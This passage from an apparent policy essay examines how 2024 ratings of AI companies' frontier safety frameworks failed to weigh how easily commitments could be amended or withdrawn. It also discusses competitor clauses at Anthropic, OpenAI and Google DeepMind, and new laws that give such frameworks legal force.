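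Those safeguards are also the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very similar to its policy. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. Anthropic could build these safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost, but it could not do the same for security against state attackers.

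### What the 2024 criteria missed

None of the 2024 reviews had a separate criterion for how easily a company could withdraw a commitment. METR and Titus gave companies credit for planning to update their policies. Such updates are necessary in a fast-moving field, but they can remove commitments. The Future of Life Institute's eight headings included pauses and adherence, but not amendments. SaferAI left out governance, where a question about amendments would have fit best.

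GovAI's rubric came closest to predicting company conduct. A grader could have used its feasibility and compliance criteria to question whether Anthropic would accept a long pause while its rivals continued. But once a company repeals a rule, ignoring that rule no longer counts as a failure to comply.

The reviewers' best warnings were in their written comments and did not show up in the scores or grades. Titus criticized the emergency exception. Anderson-Samways and colleagues worried that companies might lose customers to less careful competitors, which is close to the argument Anthropic made in 2026.

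Reviewers could have asked who can change a commitment, how much notice the company must give, and whether a competitor's behaviour can suspend it. A reviewer who compared the 2023 and October 2024 versions of Anthropic's policy on these points would have noticed the wider exception.

OpenAI's 2025 clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system raises the same issue. Reviewers could not have graded the clause in 2024, but a criterion for durability would have led them to ask whether anything in the beta framework prevented OpenAI from adding one. The clause is more constrained than a general right to change course because it sets conditions, including a public announcement.

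Even so, Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can weaken collectively when companies measure risk relative to their competitors. In an invented example, five companies relax their safeguards in turn, and each increases the total risk by 10%, which it considers too little to matter. The total risk ends up 61% higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A limit on each company's absolute risk would avoid this, but a company that kept to such a limit could fall behind its competitors, which is the problem Anthropic describes.

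Google DeepMind also began to consider competitors' risks in version 3.0 of its framework. By the end of 2025, all three companies had allowed for rivals' behaviour, whatever their rank in 2024. The rankings gave the public no useful guidance on this point, but three companies are too few to test whether ratings predict conduct in general.

### Frameworks in law

Laws now give some of these documents more force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Anthropic also lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that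 require such documents.

These laws make grading harder because a company can keep its legal commitments in a document separate from its voluntary safety policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal commitments in December 2025 and still calls its RSP voluntary. Stelling and colleagues scored the RSP because it was more comprehensive. That choice is reasonable for comparing safety plans, but a regulator may not be able to enforce a promise that earned points.

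Legal penalties may also make companies write more cautiously. SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", but a company's lawyers may prefer the second because it is harder to violate. thezvi wonders whether this is why Anthropic calls its roadmap goals non-binding, but offers no evidence. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability and regard this as part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

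A regulator can't simply adopt an existing score. Stelling and colleagues find their criteria similar to parts of the European code but have not matched the two item by item, so a framework could score 34% on their scale and satisfy the law, or score higher and lack something the law requires. Graders could make their results more useful to regulators by recording which document contains each promise, whether a law makes it enforceable, and whether the company has weakened it since the last edition.
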